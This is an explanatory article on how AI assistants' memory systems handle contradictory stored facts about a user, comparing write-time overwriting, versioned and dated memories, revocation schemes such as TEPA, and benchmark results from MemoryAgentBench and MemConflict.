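# How an AI assistant should behave when its own memories contradict each other

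## What does it mean for an assistant's memories to contradict each other?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, the assistant can leave meat out of the recipes it gives her in June. The software that makes this possible, called the memory system, extracts facts from conversations, stores them, and retrieves some for later replies. As stored facts accumulate, some contradict each other or what the user has just typed. A *memory conflict* arises when two or more retrieved memories, or a memory and the present context, cannot all guide the same reply. The *present context* is everything the assistant can see apart from memory: the current conversation, attached documents, and results from tools such as a web search.

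Assistants need a separate memory because the language models that write their replies work only from the text they receive with each request, and that text has a maximum length, called the context window. In *Memory in the LLM Era*, a comparison of twelve memory methods, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that information from earlier sessions is lost unless another component stores it and supplies it again. Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in early GPT models to more than 200,000, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives several reasons why assistants still need a separate memory. A longer window does not persist between conversations, and it offers no way to select from months of history or to delete a fact on request. Filling it also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the text's length.

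### How a conversation becomes a note

A typical memory system extracts facts, stores them, retrieves the ones that seem relevant, and places those in the model's context.

To extract memories, a language model reads part of a conversation and writes down whatever looks useful for later, usually in a sentence or two. The user seldom asks for this. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who donated their data. A search for phrases such as "remember" and "note that" found an explicit request behind only 4% of the entries. About 16% of the entries did not rest directly on what the user had said. A user can therefore have two conflicting memories stored and not know about either unless she checks the settings page.

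When saving a new fact, many systems also compare it with the old ones and may merge, revise or delete entries. Of the twelve methods that Wu and colleagues classify, ten can update existing entries, but only five can filter out obsolete or redundant ones. If neither operation catches a contradiction, both conflicting entries stay in the store.

When the user makes a request, the system scores each stored note by how similar its content is to the request and keeps the best few; one recent design keeps at most 25. The score measures how closely a note matches the topic, not whether the note is still true, so a note about a vegetarian diet and a note about a steak dinner both score well against a request for a restaurant. The system may also retrieve only one of them, in which case the model has no sign that a conflict exists.

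The last step gives the model the retrieved notes along with the request, and assistants do this differently. The software developer Simon Willison found in February 2024 that ChatGPT's saved notes appeared in the text that opens each new conversation. In September 2025 he wrote that Claude instead started each conversation blank and searched the user's actual past chats when the user asked. Anthropic, Claude's developer, had just announced that it was also adding a summary-based memory for business customers.

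With note-based memory, the model usually receives a few short sentences in place of a whole conversation, and the shortening loses information. *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that extracted facts lost 14.5% more of the wording of correct answers than the original dialogues did. In one example, the extraction step dropped the modifier "trans", so no later question that depended on that word could get a complete answer. The paper's remedy is to give each fact a pointer to the passage it came from. This pointer is a simple form of *provenance*, the record of where a memory came from, who said it and when.

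ChatGPT has moved away from separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory design, says that saved notes tend to go stale and describes a background process that keeps rewriting what ChatGPT remembers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the result is a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. Rewriting can remove a contradiction before the user makes a request. But the software may have chosen between two versions of a fact weeks earlier, out of the user's sight, and the model that answers may receive only the chosen version.

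### The vegetarian and the steak dinner

Suppose an assistant has stored two notes about a user. The first, from March, is "User is vegetarian." The second, from September, is "User had a steak dinner on Saturday." In October the user types, "Book me a table for Friday at seven." The details are ordinary. OpenAI uses "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a preference that ChatGPT should respect, and *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) uses the same example for Gemini.

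At least four different conversations could have produced the September note.

| What happened | What the user may have typed in September | What suits her on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| She changed her diet | "I'm eating meat again, and Saturday's steak dinner was worth it" | Almost any restaurant |
| She made one exception | "I broke my rule on Saturday and had the steak dinner for Dad's birthday" | Somewhere with good vegetarian food |
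| She ordered for someone else | "The steak dinner I got my flatmate on Saturday arrived cold" | Somewhere with good vegetarian food |
| The extraction step made an error | "Saturday's cauliflower steak dinner was delicious" | Somewhere with good vegetarian food |

The user could easily tell these explanations apart, and so could a model that had the September conversation in front of it, but a model with only the two notes cannot. The fact that three rows of the table support the same conclusion doesn't help, because the number of possible explanations doesn't show how likely each one is. If most people who mention a steak dinner after calling themselves vegetarian have gone back to eating meat, the first row is more likely than all the others combined.

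People who use these products already run into such trouble. The technology journalist Andrew Grush describes a case of his own in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (2026). He had run a pretend stock-market portfolio with an AI assistant and made clear that it was for fun. Almost six months later, while he was planning real investments, the assistant brought up one of the pretend stocks as something he owned and told him how much it had gained. As with the steak dinner, the memory store kept the event but lost the circumstance that gave it its meaning. Grush also warns that an assistant may keep a user's former religious views alongside the new ones and mix the two in its answers. His article offers one user's experience and advice, and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

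### Five kinds of conflict

Two papers sort memory conflicts into types to test assistants on them: *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the TANGLE benchmark. Together they describe five types.

Some memories contradict each other because of **a true later update**. The user moves house, changes jobs or divorces, and the old note becomes a *stale memory*, a stored fact that was once true but no longer is. The reporter in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) asked ChatGPT to draw her from what it remembered, and the picture included a wedding ring although she was no longer married. A memory can also go stale through the passage of time alone, without a second note. In an OpenAI example, a user back home from a trip asks for take-out that is still open and gets a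 list of all-night places in Singapore.

**A later false mention.** Some facts do not change, so a later statement that contradicts them is wrong. Tao and colleagues use birthplace, family background and education as examples. If an early note gives the user's birthplace as Leeds and a later one gives Lyon, the later note has recorded a joke, a slip, or a line of fiction the user was drafting. This looks the same as an update, since in both cases a newer note disagrees with an older one. To tell them apart, the assistant has to know whether that kind of fact can change, as a home can and a birthplace cannot. Diet is harder to judge because it can change but usually doesn't.

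**Preferences that hold in different contexts.** Tao and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. Both notes are true, and they conflict only if the system didn't keep the times of day or the request doesn't specify one. The user with the steak may eat vegetarian food at home and whatever her hosts serve when she is a guest.

Memories can contradict each other because a user's behaviour keeps reversing. The user takes up a routine, struggles with it, abandons it and tries again, like someone who goes vegetarian every January and gives up every March. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a person's sleep schedule shifts between deployments and the off-season. The latest note is accurate about the day it was written, but it is weak evidence about next month.

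Memories can contradict each other because their sources disagree. Yang and colleagues describe a user preparing an insurance claim. Her written policy requires one thing, but somebody has told her of an exception. Memories can also come from the user's own statements, inferences about her behaviour, and official records. The number of sources is growing. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and Ellis reports that Gemini also takes information from connected apps. The memory of the steak dinner could have come from a restaurant receipt in the user's inbox, with no record of who ate what.

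Facts about other people can also lead to conflicts. The note "User's flatmate likes steak" contradicts nothing about the user's own tastes, but it becomes a conflict when the extraction step drops the word "flatmate", or when the model overlooks that word among a couple of dozen other notes about food.

### Resolvable and unresolvable conflicts

How an assistant should respond depends less on which of the five kinds of conflict it faces than on whether its evidence can settle the conflict. A *resolvable conflict* is one that the available evidence settles. If the September note had been "User has started eating meat again," the March note would be stale and the assistant could ignore it. The present context can also settle a conflict. If the user asks the assistant to "book somewhere vegetarian on Friday," it knows what kind of restaurant to book, whatever the notes contain.

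In an *unresolvable conflict*, the assistant doesn't know the context, time or source it would need to decide between the memories. This happens when the coffee drinker asks for "my usual" without giving the hour. It also happens in the running example, because neither the notes nor the request show what the steak dinner meant. The user knows the answer, but the assistant can't work it out from the information it has. Tao and colleagues write questions that each have exactly one valid answer, whereas Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out the deciding information.

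The label therefore depends on the request as well as the notes. The same two notes about food are harmless if the user wants help with a spreadsheet. The label also depends on what the memory system kept. The September conversation would have settled the matter in any row of the table, so a system that stored a pointer to it could resolve an otherwise unresolvable conflict by going back to check. Some conflicts seem to need difficult judgement from the model only because the memory system lost the information that would settle them.

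### Four ways to respond

An assistant that holds both notes and has a table to book can do one of four things.

The assistant can *pick* one memory and answer from it without mentioning the other. For example, it books a vegetarian restaurant, or a steakhouse, and confirms the time. This is the quickest response and the right one when the conflict is resolvable. When it isn't, the assistant is guessing, but its reply looks as confident as if there were no conflict, and the user may not find out until she sees the menu. The choice may also vary between conversations. Grush describes how an assistant with an old and a new rule for editing his prose could alternate between them.

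An assistant *flags* a contradiction when it uses one memory and tells the user that another conflicts with it. For example, it might say, "I've booked the vegetarian place on Mill Street. I also have a note about a steak dinner in September, so let me know if you'd like somewhere else." The assistant finishes the task, and the user has one more sentence to read but can correct the choice. Because the assistant has already acted, flagging protects her only if she notices a mistake in time and the restaurant allows cancellations.

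A *hedge* expresses uncertainty or gives a conditional answer that covers the alternatives. For example, the assistant might say, "If you're avoiding meat, I'd suggest the place on Mill Street; if not, the grill by the station has a table at seven." This works well for advice, but with a booking, someone still has to choose. Sometimes a single action can cover both possibilities. If the assistant proposes a restaurant that does vegetarian food and steak equally well, the contradiction no longer matters for Friday.

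Or the assistant can *ask* the user a clarifying question before it answers or acts. The wording matters. If it asks "Should Friday's restaurant be vegetarian?", it learns the one fact it needs for the booking and doesn't have to work out what happened in September. "Are you still vegetarian?" is a worse question because a yes would not reveal whether Friday is another exception, and it invites the user to explain herself when she only wants a restaurant booked.

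Yang and colleagues use a longer list of actions. Their "commit", "conditionalize" and "clarify" correspond roughly to picking, hedging and asking. They also include checking with a better source, putting off the decision, and trying something reversible, such as booking a table that the user can cancel for free until Friday noon.

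## When can the assistant pick one memory and move on?

Suppose a user tells her assistant in February that she lives in Oakland, and in August she types "I moved to Los Angeles." In October she asks for a dentist near home. The two remembered addresses contradict each other, but the assistant should search in Los Angeles. Asking where she lives would make her repeat herself, which memory is meant to prevent. Mentioning the old address would lengthen the reply without telling her anything new.

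This conflict is easy to resolve because a person usually has one home at a time, homes change, and the user said she had moved. Other notes about Los Angeles would be weaker evidence. "User is in Los Angeles" could describe a trip. If she had reminisced in August about moving to Los Angeles in 2019, before she lived in Oakland, the newer note would record the older fact. The note about the steak dinner is even weaker evidence, since it records one meal and not a change of habit.

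The simplest rule is to use the newest memory. A memory system can apply this rule when it saves a new fact, by changing or removing the old one (*write-time resolution*). It can also keep both facts and choose between them when the user makes a request (*read-time resolution*). If the system has removed the old fact, it can't use that fact later.

### Choosing when the memory is written

Mem0 is software that developers add to an assistant to give it a memory. Its original design resolves contradictions at write time, when new information is saved. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe two phases in *Mem0*. In the first, a language model reads the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and writes down candidate facts. In the second, the system finds the ten stored memories most similar to each candidate and shows them to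 the model, which chooses one of four operations. ADD stores the candidate as a new memory, UPDATE adds complementary detail to an existing memory, DELETE removes a memory that the candidate contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.

After the Los Angeles message, the model should delete the Oakland note so that every later reply starts from the right city. The steak dinner is harder. The model could treat it as a separate event and keep both notes, or read it as a contradiction and delete "User is vegetarian." Whether the vegetarian note is kept depends on that one judgement, which GPT-4o-mini, a small model, made in the 2025 experiments when nobody was asking about restaurants.

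The model may make that judgement with very little reasoning. *AtomMem* (2026), which also gives a model tools for creating, updating and deleting memories, gives an example where new information conflicts with a stored entry naming Riccardo as Yulia's partner. The model notes the conflict and that entry 6 is more recent than entry 2, then deletes entry 2. It doesn't consider whether Yulia has a new partner or the later passage is wrong.

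Stricter instructions help with some of this. *Uni-Mem* (October 2026), a design for a trained memory manager, reserves its update tool for explicit corrections and newer versions of the same stored fact, and puts new facts in separate records. Under that instruction, the steak dinner would get its own record and the vegetarian note would stay. But the update tool still replaces the old text, so the note that the user lived in Oakland would be lost once they moved.

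Resolving contradictions when a memory is saved keeps the store small and gives every later reply a single version of each fact. MemoryPlugin's *Updates and Conflicts*, a guide from a company that sells memory software, says that each save then requires at least one extra model call, and that a wrong comparison could delete a fact without anyone noticing.

### Keeping both and choosing later

Mem0 has since dropped the design it was known for. In its migration guide, Mem0 explains that a single model call now extracts facts and adds them, with no update or delete step. When a fact changes, the new version is stored beside the old one. Mem0 says the model does better when it can concentrate on understanding the conversation without also comparing it with everything already stored. According to the current developer documentation, too, memories accumulate and the system overwrites nothing.

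Mem0 reports that its new version raised its score from 71.4 to 91.6 on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations between two people, and from 67.8 to 93.4 on LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants' memory. Extraction takes about half as long. These results show that a system can stop deleting old facts when it saves new ones and still do well on these tests. But the same release rebuilt retrieval, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from keeping old facts.

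A system that only adds notes, without changing or deleting old ones, has to deal with contradictions at retrieval. Mem0 tells developers that the most relevant and current information will come first, but the three ranking signals it lists are similarity of meaning, shared keywords, and shared people, places or things. None of them measures a note's age. According to MemoryPlugin, Mem0 compensates by writing dates into the notes, replacing "yesterday" with the actual day. The model that writes the reply can then compare the dates if both notes are retrieved.

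In an example from MemoryPlugin, a user takes almond milk in her coffee in March, then mentions in June that she has an almond sensitivity and has switched to oat milk. Both notes match a question about what she drinks. If the ranking puts the March note first and leaves out the June note, the assistant recommends almond milk, which could make her ill.

A system that resolves conflicts must also recognise when two notes concern the same thing. Searching for identical text finds only exact repeats. A similarity threshold finds more, but the right threshold depends on the model that computes the similarity. MemoryPlugin describes a more careful procedure in Graphiti, the open-source software behind the memory product Zep. Graphiti looks for exact matches between names, does not guess about vague ones such as "the team", accepts near-identical names above a set threshold, and sends only the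 remaining doubtful cases to a language model.

### Giving each fact a start and an end date

Zep can keep an old fact without leaving it to conflict with the new one. *Mem0 Migration*, Zep's guide for customers switching from Mem0, describes Zep's memory as a temporal knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things whose links are facts that can change over time. For example, a link labeled "lives in" might connect the user to Oakland.

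MemoryPlugin gives the steps by which Graphiti handles a contradiction:

1. Each fact has a date on which it became true and, if it has ended, a date on which it stopped being true.
2. When a new fact arrives, a language model judges whether it contradicts an existing one.
3. If it does, ordinary code checks that the old fact has no end date yet and that it began before the new one.
4. If both conditions hold, the code sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. It also records when the system learned of the change, and deletes nothing.

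When the user moves in August, the Oakland fact ends and the Los Angeles fact begins that month, and the graph still shows where she lived in the spring. When she reminisces about living in Los Angeles in 2019, the code leaves the Oakland fact open because it began later, this February, even though she mentioned Los Angeles more recently. A rule based only on the time of the message would have recorded the wrong city as her current home.

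Dates don't help if the model's judgement in the second step is wrong. If it decides that the steak dinner contradicts "User is vegetarian," the code will put an end date on her vegetarianism. But the old fact remains in the graph, so a later check can find and restore it. Chhikara and colleagues built a similar safeguard into a graph version of Mem0, which marked outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them. Another product, Supermemory, links the versions of a memory in a chain and labels the last one as current. According to MemoryPlugin, Supermemory also distinguishes a fact that replaces another from one that only adds to it, as when a user who has changed employers mentions that she now leads a team of five.

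### Cleaning up in the background

The large AI companies now also have their assistants resolve conflicting memories in the time between conversations, when no user is waiting for a reply. ChatGPT's background process does this partly by keeping track of dates. In an example from OpenAI, it replaces a note that the user is going to Singapore in July with a note that she went there in July 2026.

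OpenAI's own test of this ability uses prompts whose right answer changes over time. The Decoder reports that the new system succeeds on 75.1% of them, up from 52.2% for the 2025 version, so about a quarter of its answers are still wrong. The score is also weak evidence of how well the system handles two notes that disagree, because a note can become outdated without a second one contradicting it, as when a trip ends and the user never mentions it again. The steak dinner requires a different ability, because the assistant can't tell from the date whether the user still avoids meat.

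Anthropic offers a similar process to developers who build agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) with its Claude models. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced it in May as a research preview. *Dreams* explains that the process reads an existing memory store together with transcripts of past sessions and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. This still follows the newest-wins rule, but with better evidence. Rereading the September transcript, for example, could show that the steak was for the flatmate.

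The process also leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can inspect the new version and discard it if needed. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session produced each memory, and an option to return to an earlier version.

Google's Memory Bank, another service for developers, can change existing memories when it generates new ones. Google Cloud's *Generate memories* describes a step that extracts new information, followed by a consolidation step that determines whether to update or delete existing memories. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* adds that the service keeps a record of revisions, where developers can look up a memory's earlier wording. Developers can also switch consolidation off, in which case the service adds every new memory even if it contradicts an old one, according to a Google Cloud technical reference.

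So all three companies resolve some conflicts before the user's next request. They differ in what they keep and who can see it. Developers can review earlier versions of memories in Anthropic's and Google's systems. A ChatGPT user sees a summary of the current memory and can correct an entry if she notices an error.

### A recipe for finding the newest fact

If a system keeps both versions, something has to choose between them at read time. Memory systems have done badly at this even when the order is known. The standard test is the conflict task in MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark. Each system gets a long list of numbered facts, some of which appear twice with different values, and a prompt with the rule that a larger number means a newer fact. The edited facts are false in the real world, so the model must also set aside what it learned in training. The test includes single-step questions,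 which need one fact, and multi-step questions, which need a chain of them.

At the longest setting, about 262,000 tokens, HippoRAG-v2 did best among the published memory and retrieval systems, answering 54% of single-step questions correctly. Mem0 answered 18% correctly and Zep 7%. BM25, a plain keyword search with no special treatment of conflicts, answered 48% correctly. None of the 22 systems answered more than 7% of multi-step questions correctly.

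Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, blamed systems that leave the choice between versions to a language model. Their alternative for single-step questions works like this:

1. A keyword search retrieves the ten facts that best match the question.
2. A language model lists every retrieved fact that has the right subject and the right relation, with its number and the answer it gives. Its instructions tell it not to choose a winner.
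3. A line of code takes the candidate with the largest number and returns its answer. If the list is empty, it returns "no answer".

Suppose the search finds fact 112, "The user lives in Oakland," fact 340, "The user lives in Los Angeles," and fact 351, "The user's sister lives in Denver." The model should list only facts 112 and 340, and the code then picks the one with the higher number and returns Los Angeles. The rule depends on the model listing the right facts, because the same code would have returned Denver if the model had kept fact 351.

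For a multi-step question, such as who is mayor of the city where the user lives, the system splits the question into parts. It first settles the conflict over where the user lives, then uses that answer to look up the mayor. Otherwise it might look up the mayor of Oakland, the wrong city, and never find the right mayor.

At 262,000 tokens, the recipe answered 82% of single-step questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini and 93% with the larger GPT-4o. On multi-step questions, it scored 27% and 41%. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. The comparison with published scores favours the recipe in one respect, because Reddy and Challaram built it for this task and gave it the rule in advance, whereas the published scores came from general-purpose systems that they didn't rerun.

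The paper, since retitled *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), also revises its explanation and adds a version in which a language model instead of code picks the newest candidate from the list. All three versions in the table below use GPT-4o-mini and the same ten retrieved facts, with 100 questions at each length.

| How the system answers | 6K tokens | 32K | 64K | 262K | Average |
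|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly from the retrieved facts | 63% | 70% | 75% | 61% | 67.2% |
| Model lists candidates, then a model picks the newest | 70% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 76.0% |
| Model lists candidates, then code picks the newest | 71% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 78.0% |

Most of the gain comes from making the list. Once the model has written out the matching facts, it can usually pick the larger number. Using code to choose adds only two points on average and none at the longest setting, so the original title's advice was too strong. The comparison can't show exactly why the list helps, because the direct version also used a different prompt, output format and randomness setting. The practical lesson for developers is still to have the model collect all the versions of a fact before anything chooses one. Code remains useful for the last step because it makes the same choice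 every time and leaves a record that somebody can check.

The remaining errors are mostly about meaning. Reddy and Challaram examined roughly 30 wrong answers and attributed about a quarter to confusion over the subject of a fact, and another quarter to a mismatch between the wording of the question and that of the fact. Only about 5% involved an unclear order.

The recipe lost its advantage on material closer to real conversations. On 45 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, with session dates in place of serial numbers, it got 26 right and the direct method got 29, a difference that could easily be chance. The direct method solved five questions that the recipe missed. Three needed a yes or no, but the recipe returned the supporting fact. Another asked for the user's previous status, and the last asked for a calculation over an earlier period. For those two, the newest value was the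 wrong one to return, as it would be if a user asked "What was the name of my dentist before I moved?"

### When an old memory is worse than none

Read-time resolution assumes that an outdated note does little harm while stored. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens when a program keeps receiving such a note and acting on it. In their main experiment, a program must choose the right tool in a series of 160 tasks, repeated with 50 random seeds. Partway through the series, the right tool changes unannounced, and the program can learn this only from its failures.

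After the change, a program with append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, succeeded on 21% of tasks, while the same program with no memory succeeded on 31%. The old entry still matched the task perfectly, so the program kept retrieving it and making the same mistake. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with real data files and software tools, the program succeeded on 20% of tasks with append-only memory and 30% without memory.

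They also give a simple condition for when this happens. Suppose that a stale memory reaches the assistant in 60% of relevant requests and that the assistant follows it half the time. The memory then causes wrong answers in 30% of those requests (0.6 × 0.5). The user would be better off with an assistant that remembers nothing unless the memories that are still correct raise its success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

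One remedy, TEPA, gives every memory a key that identifies what it is about, such as "home city", and a value, such as "Oakland". Each later observation with the same key counts as support if the value agrees and as a conflict if it doesn't. With *s* supporting observations and *f* conflicting ones, TEPA estimates the chance that the memory still holds as (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). Once there are at least five observations and the estimate falls below 0.3, TEPA revokes the memory by moving it to an archive that ordinary retrieval doesn't search. For example, one supporting observation and five conflicting ones give an estimate of 2/8, or 0.25, so TEPA revokes the memory.

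That formula alone would keep outdated memories for too long. A memory with 20 observations in its favour would need 49 against it before it was revoked. TEPA therefore also revokes a memory when it has at least three recent results and its recent success rate is below 0.34, so one success in three is low enough to revoke it.

With revocation, the program succeeded on 95% of tasks after the change. Most of the failures came in the first few attempts, before it had enough evidence to drop the old entry. When Zhou and colleagues switched revocation off and left the rest of TEPA in place, the success rate fell back to 21%.

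Simple overwriting also scored 21%, because of how this experiment was set up. The program saved only actions that had worked, so while it kept failing with the old tool, it had nothing new to replace the old entry with. Overwriting did much better when the new facts arrived as plain statements. On MemoryAgentBench's shortest single-step setting, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash writing the answers, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89%, against 58% for append-only memory. Simple overwriting is therefore good enough for plain statements such as "I moved to Los Angeles."

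These experiments are better evidence about memory software than about chat assistants. Fixed programs made the choices in all of them except the MemoryAgentBench test. A language model that saw an old and a new note side by side might have noticed the difference. The result for user preferences is also more modest. After preferences reversed, the success rate was 14% with append-only memory, 84% with no memory, and 87% with a version of TEPA that tests new entries before using them. Revocation made the memory safe, but over the whole series this version did not reliably outperform no memory.

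An assistant that waits for repeated evidence before changing a memory can take too long to update. A user who has clearly announced a move from Oakland shouldn't have to put up with three more suggestions there. But waiting also keeps the assistant from concluding that she is no longer vegetarian after one steak dinner, or changing her birthplace because of one joke.

### When the newest memory should lose

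MemoryAgentBench counts the later version of a fact as correct by definition. MemConflict, the benchmark by Tao and colleagues, includes cases where the later version is false. A system that always chose the newest value would get those cases wrong, though it would handle every true update correctly.

Tao and colleagues built the test around 12 simulated users. A language model wrote a profile for each user, then a history of monthly conversations from January 2022 to December 2025. The average history has 52 sessions and about 204,000 tokens. True updates change facts such as residence, job or health, and the software allows only plausible changes, which rules out moving house every month. A false mention contradicts a stable fact, such as birthplace, that appeared 10 to 45 sessions earlier. Between the two mentions, the history includes similar facts about friends and relatives to make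 retrieval harder. Human reviewers checked the dialogues and the scoring.

After the conflicting session, the system has to answer a question about the fact. For preferences that depend on context, the question includes the preference, and the system has to say when it applies, for example when the user likes to drink milk. Each user has about 91 questions on true updates and 17 on each of the other two types. All six memory systems used the same small OpenAI model wherever they needed one.

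| Memory system | True update | Later false mention | Preference that depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |

MemOS did best on the questions about false mentions, but it answered only 44% of them correctly. One of the paper's authors works for MemTensor, which develops MemOS. LangMem's results are what one would expect from a system that favours new information. It came first on true updates, tied for last on false mentions, and usually failed to recall which preference went with which situation. But Mem0 did poorly on both updates and false mentions, so favouring new information can't be the whole explanation for these scores.

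Retrieval explains much of the rest. For false mentions, the memory with the true value was among LangMem's top three results only 32% of the time, and among MemOS's 57% of the time. The answering model can't keep the correct birthplace if it never receives it. On true updates, LangMem retrieved the right memory for 78% of the questions but answered only 50% correctly. Reddy and Challaram improved this answering step by having the model list the candidates first.

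Tao and colleagues also checked whether each system could recognise that its history contained a contradiction about a stable fact. The best, A-Mem, did so in 25% of cases. Memobase answered 42% of the questions about false mentions correctly but recognised the contradiction in only 7%. A system like that can pick the right memory and still be unable to tell the user that another memory contradicts it.

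Preferring the newest memory only for facts that can change would keep a false mention from replacing the user's birthplace, but it would also block real corrections. If she writes, "I was born in Lyon, you've got Leeds in your notes," the assistant should accept the correction. The wording distinguishes her message from a line in her short story, so the memory system needs to keep the wording or a pointer to it. Where the wording is unclear, it can help to consider how many memories agree and how reliable their sources are.

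### What overwriting takes away

If a write-time system treats the steak dinner as the end of the user's vegetarianism, it deletes the March note. In October, retrieval returns only the note about the steak. The model writing the reply has no evidence of a conflict, so it books a steakhouse without flagging anything, hedging or asking the user. A more capable model given only that note would do the same.

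The system also made that decision before it was clear what the decision would affect. The choice between the two notes had no consequences in September, but by October it determines whether the user can eat anything on the menu. A system that keeps both notes can wait for the request, then pick either one when little is at stake and take more care when a mistake would matter.

An assistant can instead overwrite a memory only when the evidence is clear. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests software that does this for groups of AI agents with a common memory. The software uses fixed rules rather than a language model, and it preserves disputed information. On a set of questions with answers from several providers, it made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites than a rule that always keeps the latest entry. On a synthetic memory test, it made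 45.3% fewer. This was partly because it decided fewer cases. Leaving unclear cases undecided could work well for a personal assistant, because it can ask the user about them.

Archiving the old note makes it possible to trace and undo an error, but it doesn't help the assistant notice one during a conversation unless the memory system also passes some of the history to the model. TEPA keeps revoked memories out of ordinary retrieval, and Anthropic and Google keep earlier versions for developers to consult.

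That history can be short. With "Lives in Los Angeles since August 2026; before that, Oakland," the model can use the current address and still answer a question about the old one. For the unresolved case, the system could supply "Said she was vegetarian in March; mentioned a steak dinner in September; no stated change of diet." This entry includes the dates and shows that the matter is open. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues' append-only program kept acting on an old entry because nothing marked it as out of date.

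The system can keep other old facts, but it shouldn't keep those the user has asked it to forget. If a user asks the assistant to forget her former husband's name, keeping it in an archive would defeat the request. A memory system therefore needs separate operations for replacing a fact when a newer one arrives and erasing a fact when the user asks.

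## What should win when a memory contradicts the present conversation?

Suppose the only stored note about a user's diet is "User is vegetarian," and she types, "Book me a steakhouse for Friday at seven." The assistant should book a steakhouse rather than use an old note to overrule her. A stored preference helps when the user hasn't said what she wants, but here she has. She also knows things that may not be in the assistant's memory, such as who else is coming.

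The present request therefore normally governs the present task, but it doesn't lift every restriction. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice model in which an explicit agreement from the current session can override the default rules for when the model speaks, but not tool permissions or safety rules. Likewise, a user who asks for an expensive restaurant can override her own stored preference for cheap ones, but not a spending limit her employer set on the account.

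What should happen to the stored note is a separate question. The same booking can follow from quite different circumstances.

| Situation | What the user types | What to do now | What to do with the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off exception | "Book a steakhouse for Friday. It's Dad's birthday." | Book the steakhouse | Keep "User is vegetarian" |
| Lasting change | "Book a steakhouse for Friday. I've been eating meat again since the summer." | Book the steakhouse | Mark the old note as ended |
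| Unclear | "Book a steakhouse for Friday." | Book the steakhouse | Keep the note and, at most, record the booking as an event |
| Question that presupposes an old fact | "Find me a dentist near my place in Oakland," from a user who moved to Los Angeles in August | Mention the mismatch before booking | Keep Los Angeles unless she says she has moved back |

In the unclear case, the assistant can make the booking without knowing why the user wants steak. The dentist request is different because the apparently outdated fact is in her latest message, and following it could send her to a dentist hundreds of miles from home. But she knows better than the assistant where she lives, and she may have kept the place in Oakland, so the assistant should point out the mismatch and let her decide.

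### Keeping exceptions out of the profile

Some memory designs try to prevent one-time exceptions from being saved as preferences. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, gives the example of a user who usually spends forty dollars but says "only sixty dollars tonight" when ordering snacks. The system attaches the sixty dollars to tonight's task and keeps forty in her profile, so a later session still gives forty as her usual budget. The system adds information to the profile only if a model judges that the speaker is explicitly stating a lasting fact about herself or asking the assistant to remember one. Only an explicit correction can replace a saved record.

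*CarryOn* (2026), a design for assistive robots, instructs the model not to save temporary wishes such as "I don't want meat today." If a user actually changes her diet, the new preference replaces the old one. In a logged example, the profile changes to non-vegetarian, and the robot then plans a different sandwich for the same request.

The steak dinner from September would not count as a new diet under such rules. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, states that a single purchase, order or complaint never proves on its own that something is stable, though the system can still keep it as an episode. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) builds the same distinction into the permissions attached to each memory. The assistant may recall a one-off choice when the user asks about it and may use it in recommendations, but may treat it as a lasting preference only if the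 user has explicitly stated one. The assistant could then answer "What did I eat on Saturday?" without concluding anything about her diet.

Survey data gives some support for this caution. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. An event counted as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of 470 events with complete ratings, 17.5% did so. The rate for preferences in general is probably lower, because participants chose preferences they thought the event might affect. An assistant that rewrote its notes after every new experience would usually be wrong.

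But people also change without saying so, and a system that waits for an explicit statement will miss those changes. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) points out that a burst of interest in something may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event, or the start of a lasting interest. On its test of whether systems let short-term preferences expire, GPT-5.5 with a text memory did best, at 79.9%, but still used the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases.

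A memory can also go stale because time has passed. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) said an AI companion still treated a cold from weeks earlier as current. A fixed expiry date for each type of fact won't work well. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) argues that routines vary so much between users that a memory's right lifespan depends on the person's history as well as the type of fact.

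### A true memory that doesn't apply

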